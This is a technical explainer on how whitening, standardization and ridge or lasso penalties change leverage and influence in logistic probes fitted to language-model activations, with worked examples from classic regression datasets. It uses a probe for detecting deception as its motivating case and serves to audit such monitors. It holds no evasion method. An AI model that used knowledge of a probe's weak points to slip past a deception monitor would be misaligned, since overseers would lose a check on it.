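# How whitening, normalization and regularization change which activations have high leverage on a linear probe

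## Linear probes, leverage and influence

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activations to test whether a weighted sum of those activations predicts some property of the input. For a language model, the property might be whether a statement is true or whether the text is part of an attempt to deceive. Training the probe changes only the probe's weights, not the network's.

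Some prompts in the fitting set affect the probe more than others. Most have activations similar to those of many other prompts, so changing the label of one barely changes the fit. A few have activations far from the rest, and the fit shifts towards them. Statisticians call this capacity to change the fit leverage, and have measured it in ordinary regression since the 1970s.

Finding such prompts helps people decide whether to trust a probe. Suppose a team fits a deception probe on 500 prompts, and six of the deceptive ones are long blocks of source code whose activations lie far from everything else. If those six largely determine the probe's direction, the probe may partly be detecting source code, and testing it on held-out prompts from the same collection might not reveal the problem. Labelling mistakes also do the most damage on prompts like these, so an auditor with time to re-read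 only twenty of the 500 would want to know which twenty to choose. The answer depends on how the team scaled the activations and which penalty it used, and both choices are often left at their defaults.

### The probe and its penalties

All activations come from one layer of the model at one token position. Running n prompts through the model gives n activations, each a vector of d numbers, which form the rows of an n by d matrix X. Row x_i is the activation for prompt i, and y_i is that prompt's label, 0 or 1. In language models d is often several thousand, while a fitting set may have only a few hundred prompts.

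A logistic probe has a weight vector β and an intercept b. It gives prompt i the score z_i = b + x_iᵀβ, known as the logit, and turns the score into a fitted probability p_i = 1/(1 + exp(−z_i)). The loss on prompt i is ℓ_i = −y_i log p_i − (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i), which is small when the probability agrees with the label. Fitting means choosing β and b to minimize one of these:

No penalty: Σ ℓ_i

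Ridge penalty: Σ ℓ_i + (λ/2) Σ β_j²

Lasso penalty: Σ ℓ_i + λ Σ |β_j|

The loss here is a sum over prompts, not an average, and the penalty excludes the intercept. If code instead minimizes the mean loss plus (α/2) Σ β_j², its objective has the same minimizer as the ridge objective above with λ = nα.

In the Python library scikit-learn, λ equals 1/C. The *LogisticRegression* documentation describes C as the inverse of the regularization strength and lists C=1.0 and a ridge penalty as the defaults, so a probe fitted with the default settings is a ridge probe with λ = 1. Setting l1_ratio=1 gives the lasso, and C=np.inf removes the penalty. The liblinear solver also penalizes the intercept, which requires a small change to the formulas below.

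### Leverage in least squares

Leverage is easiest to see in ordinary linear regression, where the algebra is exact. From here on let X carry one extra column of ones for the intercept and let β include b, so that the fit has k = d + 1 parameters. Least squares sets the weights to (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, and the fitted values are

ŷ = Hy, with H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, credit John Tukey with the name "hat matrix" for H, the matrix that puts the hat on y (ŷ = Hy). Its diagonal entry h_i = x_iᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_i is the leverage of prompt i. Raising the label y_i by a small amount raises the fitted value ŷ_i by h_i times that amount. H doesn't depend on the labels, so in least squares an analyst can compute every leverage without them.

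When the columns of X are linearly independent, H is a projection onto a k-dimensional space, so each leverage lies between 0 and 1 and the leverages sum to k. Their average is k/n, and Hoaglin and Welsch suggest closely examining any point with leverage above 2k/n. If a prompt's leverage is exactly 1, the probe in effect uses one whole parameter to fit that prompt, and its prediction equals the prompt's label whatever the label is.

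Leverage is also a distance. Write x̄ for the mean activation and S for the sample covariance matrix (with n − 1 in the denominator), leaving out the column of ones. The squared Mahalanobis distance of prompt i from the mean is m_i² = (x_i − x̄)ᵀS⁻¹(x_i − x̄), and

h_i = 1/n + m_i²/(n − 1).

The S⁻¹ in the middle scales each displacement relative to the spread of the data in that direction. A small displacement in a direction where the activations hardly vary can therefore contribute more than a large one in a direction where they vary a lot.

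This is why checking features one at a time can miss high-leverage prompts. Hoaglin and Welsch give an example with ten wooden beams, using specific gravity and moisture content as features to predict strength. Beam 4 has an unremarkable value on each feature, but it is both light and dry, while the other beams lie roughly along a band in which denser beams are drier. Its leverage is 0.604, the highest of the ten and just over the 2k/n threshold of 0.6. A scatter plot of the two features shows that beam 4 is unusual, but no plot would show this for a prompt with four thousand features.

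Another problem can arise with four thousand features. If n is no larger than k and the rows of X are linearly independent, least squares can match every label exactly and every leverage equals 1, so the prompts can't be ranked by leverage. Adding a penalty restores the ranking but has drawbacks that later sections examine.

### Leverage in a logistic probe

No closed formula gives the weights of a logistic probe. One standard method reaches them by repeated weighted least-squares fits, in which prompt i has weight w_i = p_i(1 − p_i). Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, extended the regression diagnostics to this setting. The key object is a weighted hat matrix, which Rodríguez, in *Regression Diagnostics for Binary Data*, writes out as

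H = W^½X(XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀW^½,

where W is the diagonal matrix of the weights w_i at the final fit. The leverage of prompt i is then

h_i = w_i · x_iᵀ(XᵀWX)⁻¹x_i.

Breheny points out in *Logistic regression* that no matrix can turn the labels into the fitted probabilities, because a logistic fit is not linear in its labels. Leverage still measures how fast a fitted probability responds to its own label. The weights satisfy Xᵀ(y − p) = 0 at the minimum, and differentiating this condition with y_i treated as continuous shows that p_i changes with y_i at a rate of exactly h_i.

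The logistic leverage of a prompt is the product of two factors. The first, x_iᵀ(XᵀWX)⁻¹x_i, grows as the prompt moves away from the others. The second, w_i, shrinks as the probe becomes more confident, from 0.25 at a fitted probability of 0.5 to 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99. A prompt very far from the others can therefore have almost no leverage if its fitted probability is close to 0 or 1, because the logistic curve is flat there and a small change to the label hardly changes the probability. SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure* warns that leverage is no longer a good guide to how far out an observation is when its fitted probability is below roughly 0.1 or above roughly 0.9.

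The data that Pregibon used show how large the effect can be. They come from 39 tests of whether a breath of a given volume and rate made the blood vessels in a finger constrict. The worked example in SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure* lists every diagnostic for every case. Case 32 has a log rate of −3.51, and no other case is below −0.92. An ordinary least-squares fit on the same two features would give it a leverage of about 0.59, nearly eight times the average of 3/39, but its leverage in the logistic fit is 0.000022. The coefficients in statsmodels' *Influence Measures for GLM Logit* give case 32 a fitted probability of constriction of about one in two million, and no constriction occurred. Case 31 has a least-squares leverage of only about 0.09, but its fitted probability of 0.72 is not close to 0 or 1, and its logistic leverage of 0.246 is the highest in the table.

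A point with low logistic leverage can still distort the fit if its label is wrong. Dividing h_i by w_i leaves the distance factor, which is about 41 for case 32 and 1.2 for case 31. This quotient is also the rate at which the prompt's logit, as opposed to its probability, responds to its label. If case 32 had been recorded with the wrong label, the fit would have had to move a long way to accommodate it, though not necessarily by 41 logits, because the linear approximation fails for a change that large. Pregibon described logistic fits as extremely sensitive to outlying responses and to extreme points in the design space, and a point like case 32 becomes dangerous when it is both. For an auditor who suspects labelling errors, h_i/w_i is worth listing next to h_i.

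None of these formulas has a penalty in it. With a ridge penalty, the condition at the minimum becomes Xᵀ(y − p) = λβ, and the same differentiation gives

h_i = w_i · x_iᵀA⁻¹x_i, with A = XᵀWX + λI,

where I has a zero in the intercept's place because the intercept carries no penalty. This is the ridge leverage. Plummer (2026), in *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence*, gives a counterpart for least squares, in which a Gaussian prior on the weights does the work of the penalty. The sum of the ridge leverages, called the effective degrees of freedom, is smaller than k whenever the penalty has any effect.

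For most real probes, only this penalized version can be computed. When there are more features than prompts, some direction in activation space will usually separate the two classes perfectly. An unpenalized logistic fit then has no finite solution. The probe's coefficients grow without limit, every w_i tends to zero, and XᵀWX has no inverse.

### From leverage to influence

A prompt's leverage measures how far it could move the fit. Its influence is how far the fit actually moves when the prompt is removed, which depends on both its leverage and its residual y_i − p_i, the difference between its label and its fitted probability.

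The link between the two takes only a few lines to derive. At the full ridge fit the gradient of the objective is zero. Delete prompt i, and what is left of the gradient is x_i(y_i − p_i), while the curvature matrix drops from A to A − w_i x_i x_iᵀ. One Newton step from the old weights moves them by minus the inverse of the new curvature times the new gradient. The Sherman–Morrison identity, a standard formula for inverting a matrix after a change of this kind, reduces that step to

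change in β ≈ −A⁻¹x_i(y_i − p_i)/(1 − h_i).

Prompt i shifts the probe's weights along A⁻¹x_i, by an amount proportional to its residual and to the length of A⁻¹x_i. The factor 1/(1 − h_i) also scales the shift. It is close to 1 for most prompts and becomes very large for a prompt whose leverage is close to 1. Hoaglin and Welsch show that the corresponding formula for unpenalized least squares, with XᵀX in place of A, is exact.

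A small example that can be checked by hand has five prompts, one feature and a probe fitted by least squares, so the results are exact. The feature values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with mean 4. The squared deviations sum to 50, so each prompt's leverage is 1/5 plus its squared deviation divided by 50. The table gives two sets of labels that differ only in whether prompt 2 or prompt 3 is labeled 1. It also includes Cook's distance, a summary of influence defined in the next paragraphs.

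| Prompt | Feature | Leverage | Labels A | Residual A | Cook's distance A | Labels B | Residual B | Cook's distance B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.28 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.32 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.11 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.12 | 3.53 |

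Prompt 5 has a leverage of 0.92 under both sets of labels. Under labels A, the line fitted to the other four prompts passes exactly through prompt 5. Its residual is therefore zero, and deleting it leaves the slope at 0.10, so it has no influence despite its high leverage.

Under labels B, prompt 5 has a residual of 0.12, still the smallest in its column. Yet deleting the prompt flips the sign of the probe's slope, from 0.08 to −0.10. The residual is small because prompt 5 has high leverage and pulls the fitted line toward it. Dividing the residual by 1 − h_i, which is 0.08 here, corrects for this and gives 1.5, the distance between prompt 5's label and the line fitted to the other four prompts. A small residual is therefore reassuring only if it stays small after this division.

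Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, put the two ingredients into one number. Cook's distance measures how far the whole weight vector moves on deletion, in units set by the uncertainty of the fit:

D_i = (t_i²/k) · h_i/(1 − h_i),

where t_i is the studentized residual, the residual divided by its own standard error. Very different prompts can have the same distance. In an example of Cook's, a point with leverage 0.9 and a studentized residual of 1 has exactly as much influence as a point with leverage 0.25 and a studentized residual of 5.2. The reason for looking at them would differ, since only the 5.2 suggests a wrong label.

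The same pattern appears in real data. In a standard set of 13 observations that Cook analyses, observation 10 has a leverage of about 0.70 but a studentized residual of only 0.21, so its Cook's distance is 0.02. Observation 3 has a lower leverage, about 0.58, but a larger residual, 1.05, so its distance is 0.30. Among the wooden beams, Hoaglin and Welsch find the reverse: beam 6 has a large studentized residual (2.2) but a leverage of only 0.148. Removing it changes the coefficients about a quarter as much as removing beam 1 or beam 4 does.

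For logistic regression, Pregibon's one-step version replaces t_i with the Pearson residual (y_i − p_i)/√w_i, divided by √(1 − h_i). SAS prints this version as C, without the division by k. In the breathing data, case 31 has the highest leverage but a C of 0.17. Cases 4 and 18 have leverages of 0.087 and 0.095, not far above the average of 0.077, but C values of 1.29 and 0.98. In both cases, the vessels constricted although the fitted probability of constriction was low. By SAS's figures, deleting case 4 shifts each of the three coefficients by about one standard error, while deleting case 31 shifts none by more than 0.14 standard errors. A screen at 2k/n would have flagged cases 13, 29 and 31 but missed cases 4 and 18, the two most influential.

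With 0/1 labels, the residual also determines the weight, since w_i = |y_i − p_i|(1 − |y_i − p_i|), so a prompt's weight goes to zero as its residual does. A prompt that lies far from the others but agrees with them has high leverage and a tiny residual in least squares, and therefore tends to have low leverage in a logistic probe, like case 32. Deleting it changes little in either case, but someone who ranks prompts by logistic leverage alone will miss it.

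The logistic deletion formula gives a one-step approximation, which is least accurate for the most influential points. Breheny says one-step figures are usually pretty good but may be quite different from the truth for a point with very large influence. According to statsmodels, they understate large changes, though the influential points still stand out. A sensible routine would be to rank all the prompts with the formula and then refit the probe without each of the top few in turn.

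Being influential is also not a reason to discard a prompt. Hoaglin and Welsch insist that the decision cannot be automatic, because extreme points often carry the most information about a coefficient, and dropping them can make its estimate much less precise. In the deception example, the six source-code prompts may be the only evidence of how the model represents deception in code. The auditor learns that the probe's behaviour on code depends on those six prompts.

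### Preprocessing before the fit

The discussion so far takes X as given, but few teams fit a probe to raw activations. Standardizing centres each feature and divides it by its standard deviation over the prompts. Whitening applies a linear map to the centred activations so that the features are uncorrelated and each has unit variance. Per-prompt normalization divides each prompt's activation by its own size. All three change the X used to compute the hat matrix. With a ridge or lasso penalty, even changing the units of a single feature can change how the prompts rank by leverage.

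## Why leverage without a penalty ignores linear rescaling

Suppose a team fits a probe without a penalty, divides one feature by 10 and fits the probe again. Because nothing penalizes larger weights, the new probe gives that feature ten times the weight and makes the same predictions. The leverages also stay the same, as they do under any invertible linear map of the features, including standardizing and whitening.

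### The proof for least squares

Keep the column of ones in X and let M be an invertible k by k matrix. Replacing X by XM makes each new column a weighted sum of the old ones. The new hat matrix is

XM(MᵀXᵀXM)⁻¹MᵀXᵀ = XM · M⁻¹(XᵀX)⁻¹(Mᵀ)⁻¹ · MᵀXᵀ = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ = H.

Geometry also explains why linear rescaling leaves leverage unchanged. Hoaglin and Welsch describe the fitted values as the perpendicular projection of y onto the column space of X, the set of all vectors Xβ. Because M is invertible, XM has the same column space, so the projection is the same. *Conditioning of Leverage Scores and Computation by QR Decomposition* (2014) defines the leverage of prompt i directly from that space, as the squared length of row i in any matrix whose columns are an orthonormal basis for it. This definition doesn't depend on the units of the features. Computing leverage this way is also safer than inverting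 XᵀX.

Standardizing and whitening both replace x_i by Rᵀ(x_i − c), where c is the mean activation. For standardizing, R is diagonal and holds one over each feature's standard deviation. For whitening, the columns of R are the principal directions, each divided by the standard deviation along it. With the column of ones placed first, the matching M is

M = [1, −cᵀR; 0, R],

which is invertible exactly when R is. Standardizing therefore qualifies if no feature is constant. Whitening qualifies if the covariance matrix has full rank, which requires more prompts than features.

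These maps change distances but not leverages. The table shows how far three of Hoaglin and Welsch's ten wooden beams are from the mean beam under four versions of the same two features.

| Version of the features | Beam 1 | Beam 3 | Beam 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific gravity and moisture, as recorded | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Specific gravity multiplied by 1,000 | 4.09 | 108.91 | 54.11 |
| Standardized | 1.31 | 2.04 | 1.34 |
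| Whitened | 1.69 | 1.69 | 2.13 |
| Leverage under all four versions | 0.418 | 0.417 | 0.604 |

In the recorded units, beam 1 is the farthest of the ten from the mean, because moisture varies by whole units and specific gravity only by hundredths. Multiplying specific gravity by 1,000, which roughly converts it to kilograms per cubic metre, makes beam 3 the farthest. Standardizing also makes beam 3 the farthest and puts beam 4 sixth. Whitening makes beam 4 the farthest, because ordinary distance between whitened points is Mahalanobis distance. Leverage depends only on Mahalanobis distance from the mean, so beam 4 also has the highest leverage.

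### The proof for a logistic probe

The weights w_i in the logistic hat matrix come from the fit, so the proof needs one more step. The loss depends on β only through the scores Xβ. Replacing X by XM leaves the set of possible score vectors as it was, and the best vector in that set is still the best. The fitted weights become M⁻¹β, while the scores, the probabilities p_i and the diagonal matrix W stay the same. The new hat matrix is then

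W^½XM(MᵀXᵀWXM)⁻¹MᵀXᵀW^½ = H,

by the same cancellation as before. Theorists use this property routinely. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, assume that Gaussian features have the identity as their covariance matrix, and lose no generality because the problem is invariant under invertible linear maps.

Linear rescaling also leaves most measures of influence unchanged, including Cook's distance and Pregibon's one-step version of it, which depend only on leverages and residuals. An analyst who deletes a prompt will get the same predictions whether or not they recompute the means and standard deviations before refitting. However, rescaling multiplies the resulting shift in β by M⁻¹, which can change its length. Ranking prompts by that length can therefore give a different order in different units, even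 without a penalty.

The invariance holds under four conditions:

- **The map is invertible.** Dropping moisture from the beam data cuts beam 4's leverage from 0.604 to 0.178. Keeping only the top few principal directions of the activations also loses information. Adding redundant features is harmless: *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2023) gives a version of the result that allows for them, with a pseudoinverse in place of the inverse.
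- **Every prompt goes through the same map.** A map estimated from the prompts themselves, such as standardizing, still counts. Dividing each activation by its own size, as LayerNorm does, doesn't.
- **The fit has no penalty.** A penalty on β is not the same cost as a penalty on M⁻¹β.
- **The fit is finite, and the solver has reached it.** scikit-learn's *Linear Models* lists two solvers, sag and saga, as not robust to unscaled data. If standardizing changes the leverages of an unpenalized probe that should have a finite fit, the likely explanation is that one of the two runs stopped early.

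### Centring and the intercept

Centring is the one part of standardizing and whitening that is harmless even with a penalty, provided that the intercept is free. For any vector c,

b + x_iᵀβ = (b + cᵀβ) + (x_i − c)ᵀβ.

Subtracting c from every activation changes the intercept from b to b + cᵀβ and leaves β unchanged. A ridge or lasso penalty that excludes the intercept has the same value before and after, so the fitted probabilities don't change. The ridge leverages don't change either, because when R is the identity, the curvature matrix A becomes MᵀAM and the M's cancel as they did without a penalty.

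The argument fails if the probe has no intercept or if the penalty also applies to the intercept. The table gives the least-squares leverages of the five earlier prompts, with feature values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with and without centring.

| Feature | Free intercept, λ = 1, raw or centred | No intercept, λ = 0, raw | No intercept, λ = 0, centred | Penalized intercept, λ = 1, raw | Penalized intercept, λ = 1, centred |
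|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.376 | 0.008 | 0.180 | 0.251 | 0.343 |
| 2 | 0.278 | 0.031 | 0.080 | 0.194 | 0.245 |
| 3 | 0.220 | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.168 | 0.186 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.123 | 0.000 | 0.174 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.906 | 0.769 | 0.720 | 0.858 | 0.873 |

Without an intercept, the prompt at 4 has the second-highest leverage on raw features and none on centred ones. Centring moves it to zero, where a probe without an intercept scores it zero whatever its label. Penalizing the intercept has a milder effect here than omitting it, but the prompts at 3 and 4 still swap places in the leverage ranking.

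In scikit-learn, only the liblinear solver penalizes the intercept, according to the user guide's table row "Penalize the intercept (bad)". The reference page for logistic regression explains that liblinear appends a constant feature with the value `intercept_scaling` and penalizes its weight like any other. If that value is s, the intercept b is s times the weight, so a ridge penalty on the weight is (λ/2)(b/s)². At the default s = 1, the intercept is penalized as much as any other weight, while s = 100 divides the penalty for the same b by 10,000.

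Liblinear penalizes the intercept, and two groups of probes are likely to have been fitted with it. The first is probes from older code that names no solver, since liblinear was the default before scikit-learn 0.22. The second is lasso probes, which only liblinear and saga can fit in that library. If liblinear is necessary, it is better to centre the activations first. The penalty then pulls the probe towards a probability of one half at the mean activation, which is fairly harmless when the classes are balanced. On raw activations it pulls towards one half at the origin, which may be far from every prompt's activations.

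### When there are more features than prompts

So an analyst with plenty of prompts and no penalty can forget about scaling. Probes on language models rarely have plenty of prompts.

Once k reaches n, the rows of X are linearly independent if the activations are in general position. The column space of X then fills n-dimensional space, so every leverage is 1. When the rows are not independent, unpenalized leverage can reveal only redundancy among the prompts. For example, two prompts with identical activations each have a leverage of ½ if all the other rows are independent.

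The ranking becomes hard to use well before this. With 500 prompts and 449 features, the average leverage is already 0.9. Hoaglin and Welsch's cut-off of 2k/n exceeds 1, the maximum possible leverage, once k is more than half of n, so it can't flag anything beyond that point.

Influence measures also fail when every leverage is 1, because every least-squares residual is then 0 and the deletion formula divides zero by zero. *High-dimensional influence measure* (2013) notes that the classical Cook's distance is not directly computable with more features than observations. It instead measures how much each feature's correlation with the label changes when an observation is removed. *Adaptive Influence Diagnostics in High-Dimensional Regression* (2025) keeps the form of Cook's distance but uses sparse estimates from a lasso, and standardizes the features first so that the penalty doesn't depend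 on their units. Both methods give results that depend on the choice of coordinates. Correlations don't depend on the units of each feature, but they change when whitening mixes features, and a lasso is sensitive to both units and mixing.

### When the classes separate

An unpenalized logistic probe has no finite fit when some β separates the classes perfectly, because doubling that β lowers the loss on every prompt. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, cite Albert and Anderson's result that a finite fit exists if and only if the two classes overlap. The classes don't count as overlapping if a few prompts lie exactly on the boundary and all the others fall on their correct sides.

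When k is at least n and the rows are linearly independent, the classes are always linearly separable, even if the labels are random. This is because we can choose β to produce any list of scores, including one whose signs all match the labels.

With fewer features, the classes may or may not separate, and Candès and Sur calculate the probability for Gaussian features when n and d are both large. If the labels are balanced and unrelated to the features, the classes almost always separate once d/n exceeds ½, which is about 250 features for 500 prompts. Unbalanced labels lower this threshold, to 0.255 when 90% of the labels are in one class. In simulations of that case with 4,000 observations, a finite fit always existed when d/n was below 0.24 and never when it was above 0.28.

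A real relationship between features and labels also lowers the threshold, which falls to zero as the signal becomes perfectly clear. Chardon and colleagues show that the number of observations needed for a finite fit grows roughly as d multiplied by the strength of the signal. An unpenalized probe is therefore least likely to have a finite fit for the properties that a layer represents most clearly. These thresholds assume Gaussian features and a correct logistic model, so they are only a guide for real activations.

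If an unpenalized logistic probe has no finite fit on the raw activations, invertible linear rescaling, including whitening, can't give it one. Candès and Sur point out that multiplying the features by a non-singular matrix preserves the existence of a separating hyperplane, which rules out a finite fit. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) adds that the threshold for a finite fit doesn't depend on the details of the features' covariance.

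Software may still print leverages for such a probe, but their ranking can depend on when the solver stopped. Take four prompts with feature values −2, −1, 1 and 2 and labels 0, 0, 1 and 1. The intercept is 0 by symmetry, and the slope grows for as long as the solver runs. If the solver stops at a slope of 1, the leverage formula gives 0.51 for each outer prompt and 0.49 for each inner one. If it stops at a slope of 4, the outer prompts get 0.04 each and the inner ones 0.96.

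### Scale returns with the penalty

Researchers who fit probes to language models encounter this problem. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes at every layer of six instruction-tuned models, on six datasets, and report that the labelled activations are often nearly separable. They added a ridge penalty to restore a finite solution and chose its strength using validation data. They also standardized the features first, so that a few high-variance features wouldn't dominate the tuning.

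Gao and colleagues compared their tuned probes with probes whose penalty was fixed at 1/n on the mean loss, where n is the number of training prompts. This is equivalent to λ = 1 on the summed loss, which matches scikit-learn's default. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points across layers, models and datasets. They also refitted probes 20 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the data, and compared the resulting directions. The median absolute cosine similarity was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 with the fixed penalty. This suggests that the penalty affects how much a probe depends on the particular prompts in its fitting set, although removing prompts at random doesn't show which individual prompts matter.

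A probe trained without a penalty still depends on the scale of its features if gradient descent is stopped early. With features XM, a gradient step of size η on the new weights changes the equivalent weights on the original features by −ηMMᵀg, where g is the gradient with respect to the original weights. Multiplying one feature by 10 therefore makes the step along it 100 times larger.

After a single gradient step from zero, prompt i's score responds to its own label at a rate of ηx_iᵀx_i, which is η times the sum of 1 and the squared length of its activation. On centred features that length is the distance from the mean, so the beam table shows that beam 1 responds most in the recorded units, beam 3 after standardizing and beam 4 after whitening. Running for longer doesn't remove the dependence on scaling when the classes are separable, because gradient descent then approaches the max-margin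 classifier. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that this classifier favours high-variance directions.

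## How a ridge penalty makes leverage depend on scale

Dividing one feature by 10 doesn't change an unpenalized probe's predictions or any prompt's leverage, because the probe can give that feature ten times the weight. A ridge penalty grows with the square of the weight, so the penalty on that larger weight is 100 times as large. The refitted probe therefore relies less on the feature, and prompts with unusual values of it have less leverage.

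### Leverage along each principal direction

The algebra is again exact for least squares, where the ridge fit minimizes half the sum of squared residuals plus (λ/2) Σ β_j². Centring is harmless with a free intercept, so from here on let X hold the centred activations, without the column of ones. The ridge leverage of prompt i is then

h_i(λ) = 1/n + x_iᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x_i,

where the 1/n comes from the intercept.

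The singular value decomposition writes X as USVᵀ. The columns v_j of V are the principal directions of the activations, S is a diagonal matrix of singular values s_j, and the columns of U are orthonormal. Along v_j, the matrix XᵀX + λI multiplies by s_j² + λ, so its inverse divides by the same number. Prompt i lies at u_ij s_j along v_j, which gives

h_i(λ) = 1/n + Σ_j u_ij² · s_j²/(s_j² + λ).

Here s_j² is the sum over all prompts of the squared distance from the mean along direction j, or n − 1 times the variance. The factor u_ij² is the fraction of that sum that comes from prompt i. Without a penalty, a prompt's leverage is 1/n plus the sum of these fractions over all directions, so the variances don't affect it. The last factor is the proportion of direction j's contribution to leverage that remains under the penalty. It is close to 1 when s_j² is much larger than λ, ½ when they are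 equal, and close to 0 when s_j² is much smaller.

The surviving proportion in each direction, s_j²/(s_j² + λ), shrinks as λ grows, so every prompt's leverage falls. Steece (1986), in *Regressor space outliers in ridge regression*, derived an expression for ridge leverage and showed that it falls steadily, with the greatest fall for observations lying mostly along the directions of least variance. Differentiating the proportion with respect to λ shows that a further small increase in λ removes the most leverage where s_j² = λ, since directions with much smaller s_j² have already lost most of theirs.

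Several fields have used the same quantity. Hellton, Lingjærde and De Bin (2019), in *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter*, credit Walker and Birch (1988) with adapting DFFITS to ridge regression. DFFITS is a standardized measure of how far deleting an observation moves its own fitted value. El Alaoui and Mahoney (2014), in *Fast Randomized Kernel Methods With Statistical Guarantees*, introduced the name "λ-ridge leverage scores" while studying which columns of a large matrix of similarities between data points to sample so that a regression on the smaller matrix would predict nearly as well. Their formula has nλ where this one has λ, so a value of λ from their work must be multiplied by n to be used here.

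The decomposition also makes leverage convenient to compute. The function described in R Documentation's *Leverages* uses it to compute the diagonal of the ridge hat matrix without forming the full n by n matrix. For least squares, one decomposition gives the leverages at every λ.

### Effective degrees of freedom

Along each direction the fractions u_ij² sum to 1 over the prompts. The effective degrees of freedom are therefore

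df(λ) = Σ_i h_i(λ) = 1 + Σ_j s_j²/(s_j² + λ).

As λ grows from zero, df(λ) falls from one plus the rank of X towards 1, the value for a probe that fits only an intercept. Hellton and colleagues use a model without an intercept, so their version of df(λ) lacks the 1.

*Fast Low-Rank Tensor Decomposition by Ridge Leverage Score Sampling* (Fahrbach, Ghadiri and Fu, 2021) shows that a ridge fit is the same as an unpenalized fit with d extra rows of data, one for each feature. The extra row for feature j has √λ in column j, zeros elsewhere and a label of zero. The real prompts have the same leverages in this enlarged data set as in the ridge fit, and the extra rows have the leverage that the penalty removes from the real prompts.

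Scale matters because these extra rows sit at the same distance, √λ, along every feature axis. Rescaling a feature moves the real prompts but not the extra rows. With λ = 100, the extra row for a feature with a standard deviation of 10 lies one standard deviation from the mean and has little leverage. For a feature with a standard deviation of 1, the extra row lies ten standard deviations from the mean, farther than any real prompt is likely to be.

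Two probes with the same effective degrees of freedom can divide them among the prompts very differently. *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) shows that an uneven division increases leave-one-out prediction error in least squares. Predicting observation i from the others adds h_i/(1 − h_i) times the noise variance to the expected squared error, where h_i is its leverage. This term rises ever more steeply with h_i, so for a given total leverage, the total error is lowest when all the leverages are equal. With 100 observations and ten predictors, skewed predictors raised the largest leverage from 0.11 to 0.68.

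The residual correction from the first section carries over to ridge least squares. Hellton and colleagues give the error on a left-out observation as its residual divided by 1 − h_i(λ), which is exact when λ stays fixed. (If cross-validation chooses λ again after the deletion, the choice itself may change.)

### Two prompts that change places

This example uses 100 prompts and two centred, uncorrelated features with XᵀX = diag(10000, 100), so the standard deviations are about 10 and 1. Prompt A is at (30, 0), about three standard deviations out along the first feature, and prompt B is at (0, 4), about four standard deviations out along the second. The table omits the intercept's contribution of 0.01 to leverage, which is the same for both prompts.

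| λ | Leverage of A | Leverage of B | Sum over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.160 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.158 | 1.99 |
| 100 | 0.089 | 0.080 | 1.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.51 |

Without a penalty, A has leverage 900/10,000 = 0.09 and B has 16/100 = 0.16, so B ranks higher. At λ = 100, A has 900/10,100 ≈ 0.089 and B has 16/200 = 0.08. The penalty has reduced A's leverage by about 1% and B's by half, so A now ranks higher. Their leverages are equal at λ ≈ 79.

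Prompt A has the higher leverage, but prompt B can move the weights further. In the deletion formula, the shift in the weights is proportional to (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x_i. At λ = 100, this vector has length 30/10,100, or about 0.003, for A and 4/200, or 0.02, for B. If the two prompts have the same left-out error, deleting B moves the weight vector nearly seven times as far as deleting A. Someone who wants the probe for its direction as well as its predictions needs to check both leverage and weight shift.

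### Rescaling features is the same as changing the penalty

Suppose a team replaces every activation x_i by Rᵀx_i, where R is an invertible d by d matrix, so that the feature matrix becomes XR. Call the weights of the new ridge probe γ. Its scores are XRγ plus the intercept, so it predicts exactly what a probe on the original features with weights β = Rγ would predict. In terms of β, its penalty is

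(λ/2) γᵀγ = (λ/2) (R⁻¹β)ᵀ(R⁻¹β) = (λ/2) βᵀ(RRᵀ)⁻¹β.

For both logistic and least-squares probes, a ridge fit on the rescaled features is therefore equivalent to a fit on the original features with a different quadratic penalty. In least squares, the leverage of example i after rescaling is 1/n + x_iᵀ(XᵀX + λ(RRᵀ)⁻¹)⁻¹x_i.

If R is a rotation, then RRᵀ = I and the ridge leverages do not change. For example, expressing the activations in the basis of their principal directions leaves the leverages the same, as long as every direction is kept.

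If R multiplies every feature by the same constant c, then RRᵀ = c²I and the only effect is to replace λ by λ/c². Dividing both features in the example by 10 and fitting with λ = 1 therefore gives the leverages in the λ = 100 row, where A has higher leverage than B. Similarly, if one layer's activations are ten times as large as another's but otherwise alike, scikit-learn's default of λ = 1 is effectively 100 times weaker for the larger activations.

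Any other R penalizes some combinations of weights more than others. When R multiplies feature j by r_j, the penalty on the original weight β_j becomes λ/r_j². Doubling only the second feature in the example cuts its penalty from 100 to 25 and raises B's leverage from 0.080 to 16/125 = 0.128, so B again has the highest leverage. Standardizing the features would have the same effect on the ranking. In least squares with this penalty, enlarging a feature never lowers any prompt's leverage, but it raises leverage most for prompts that stand out along that feature.

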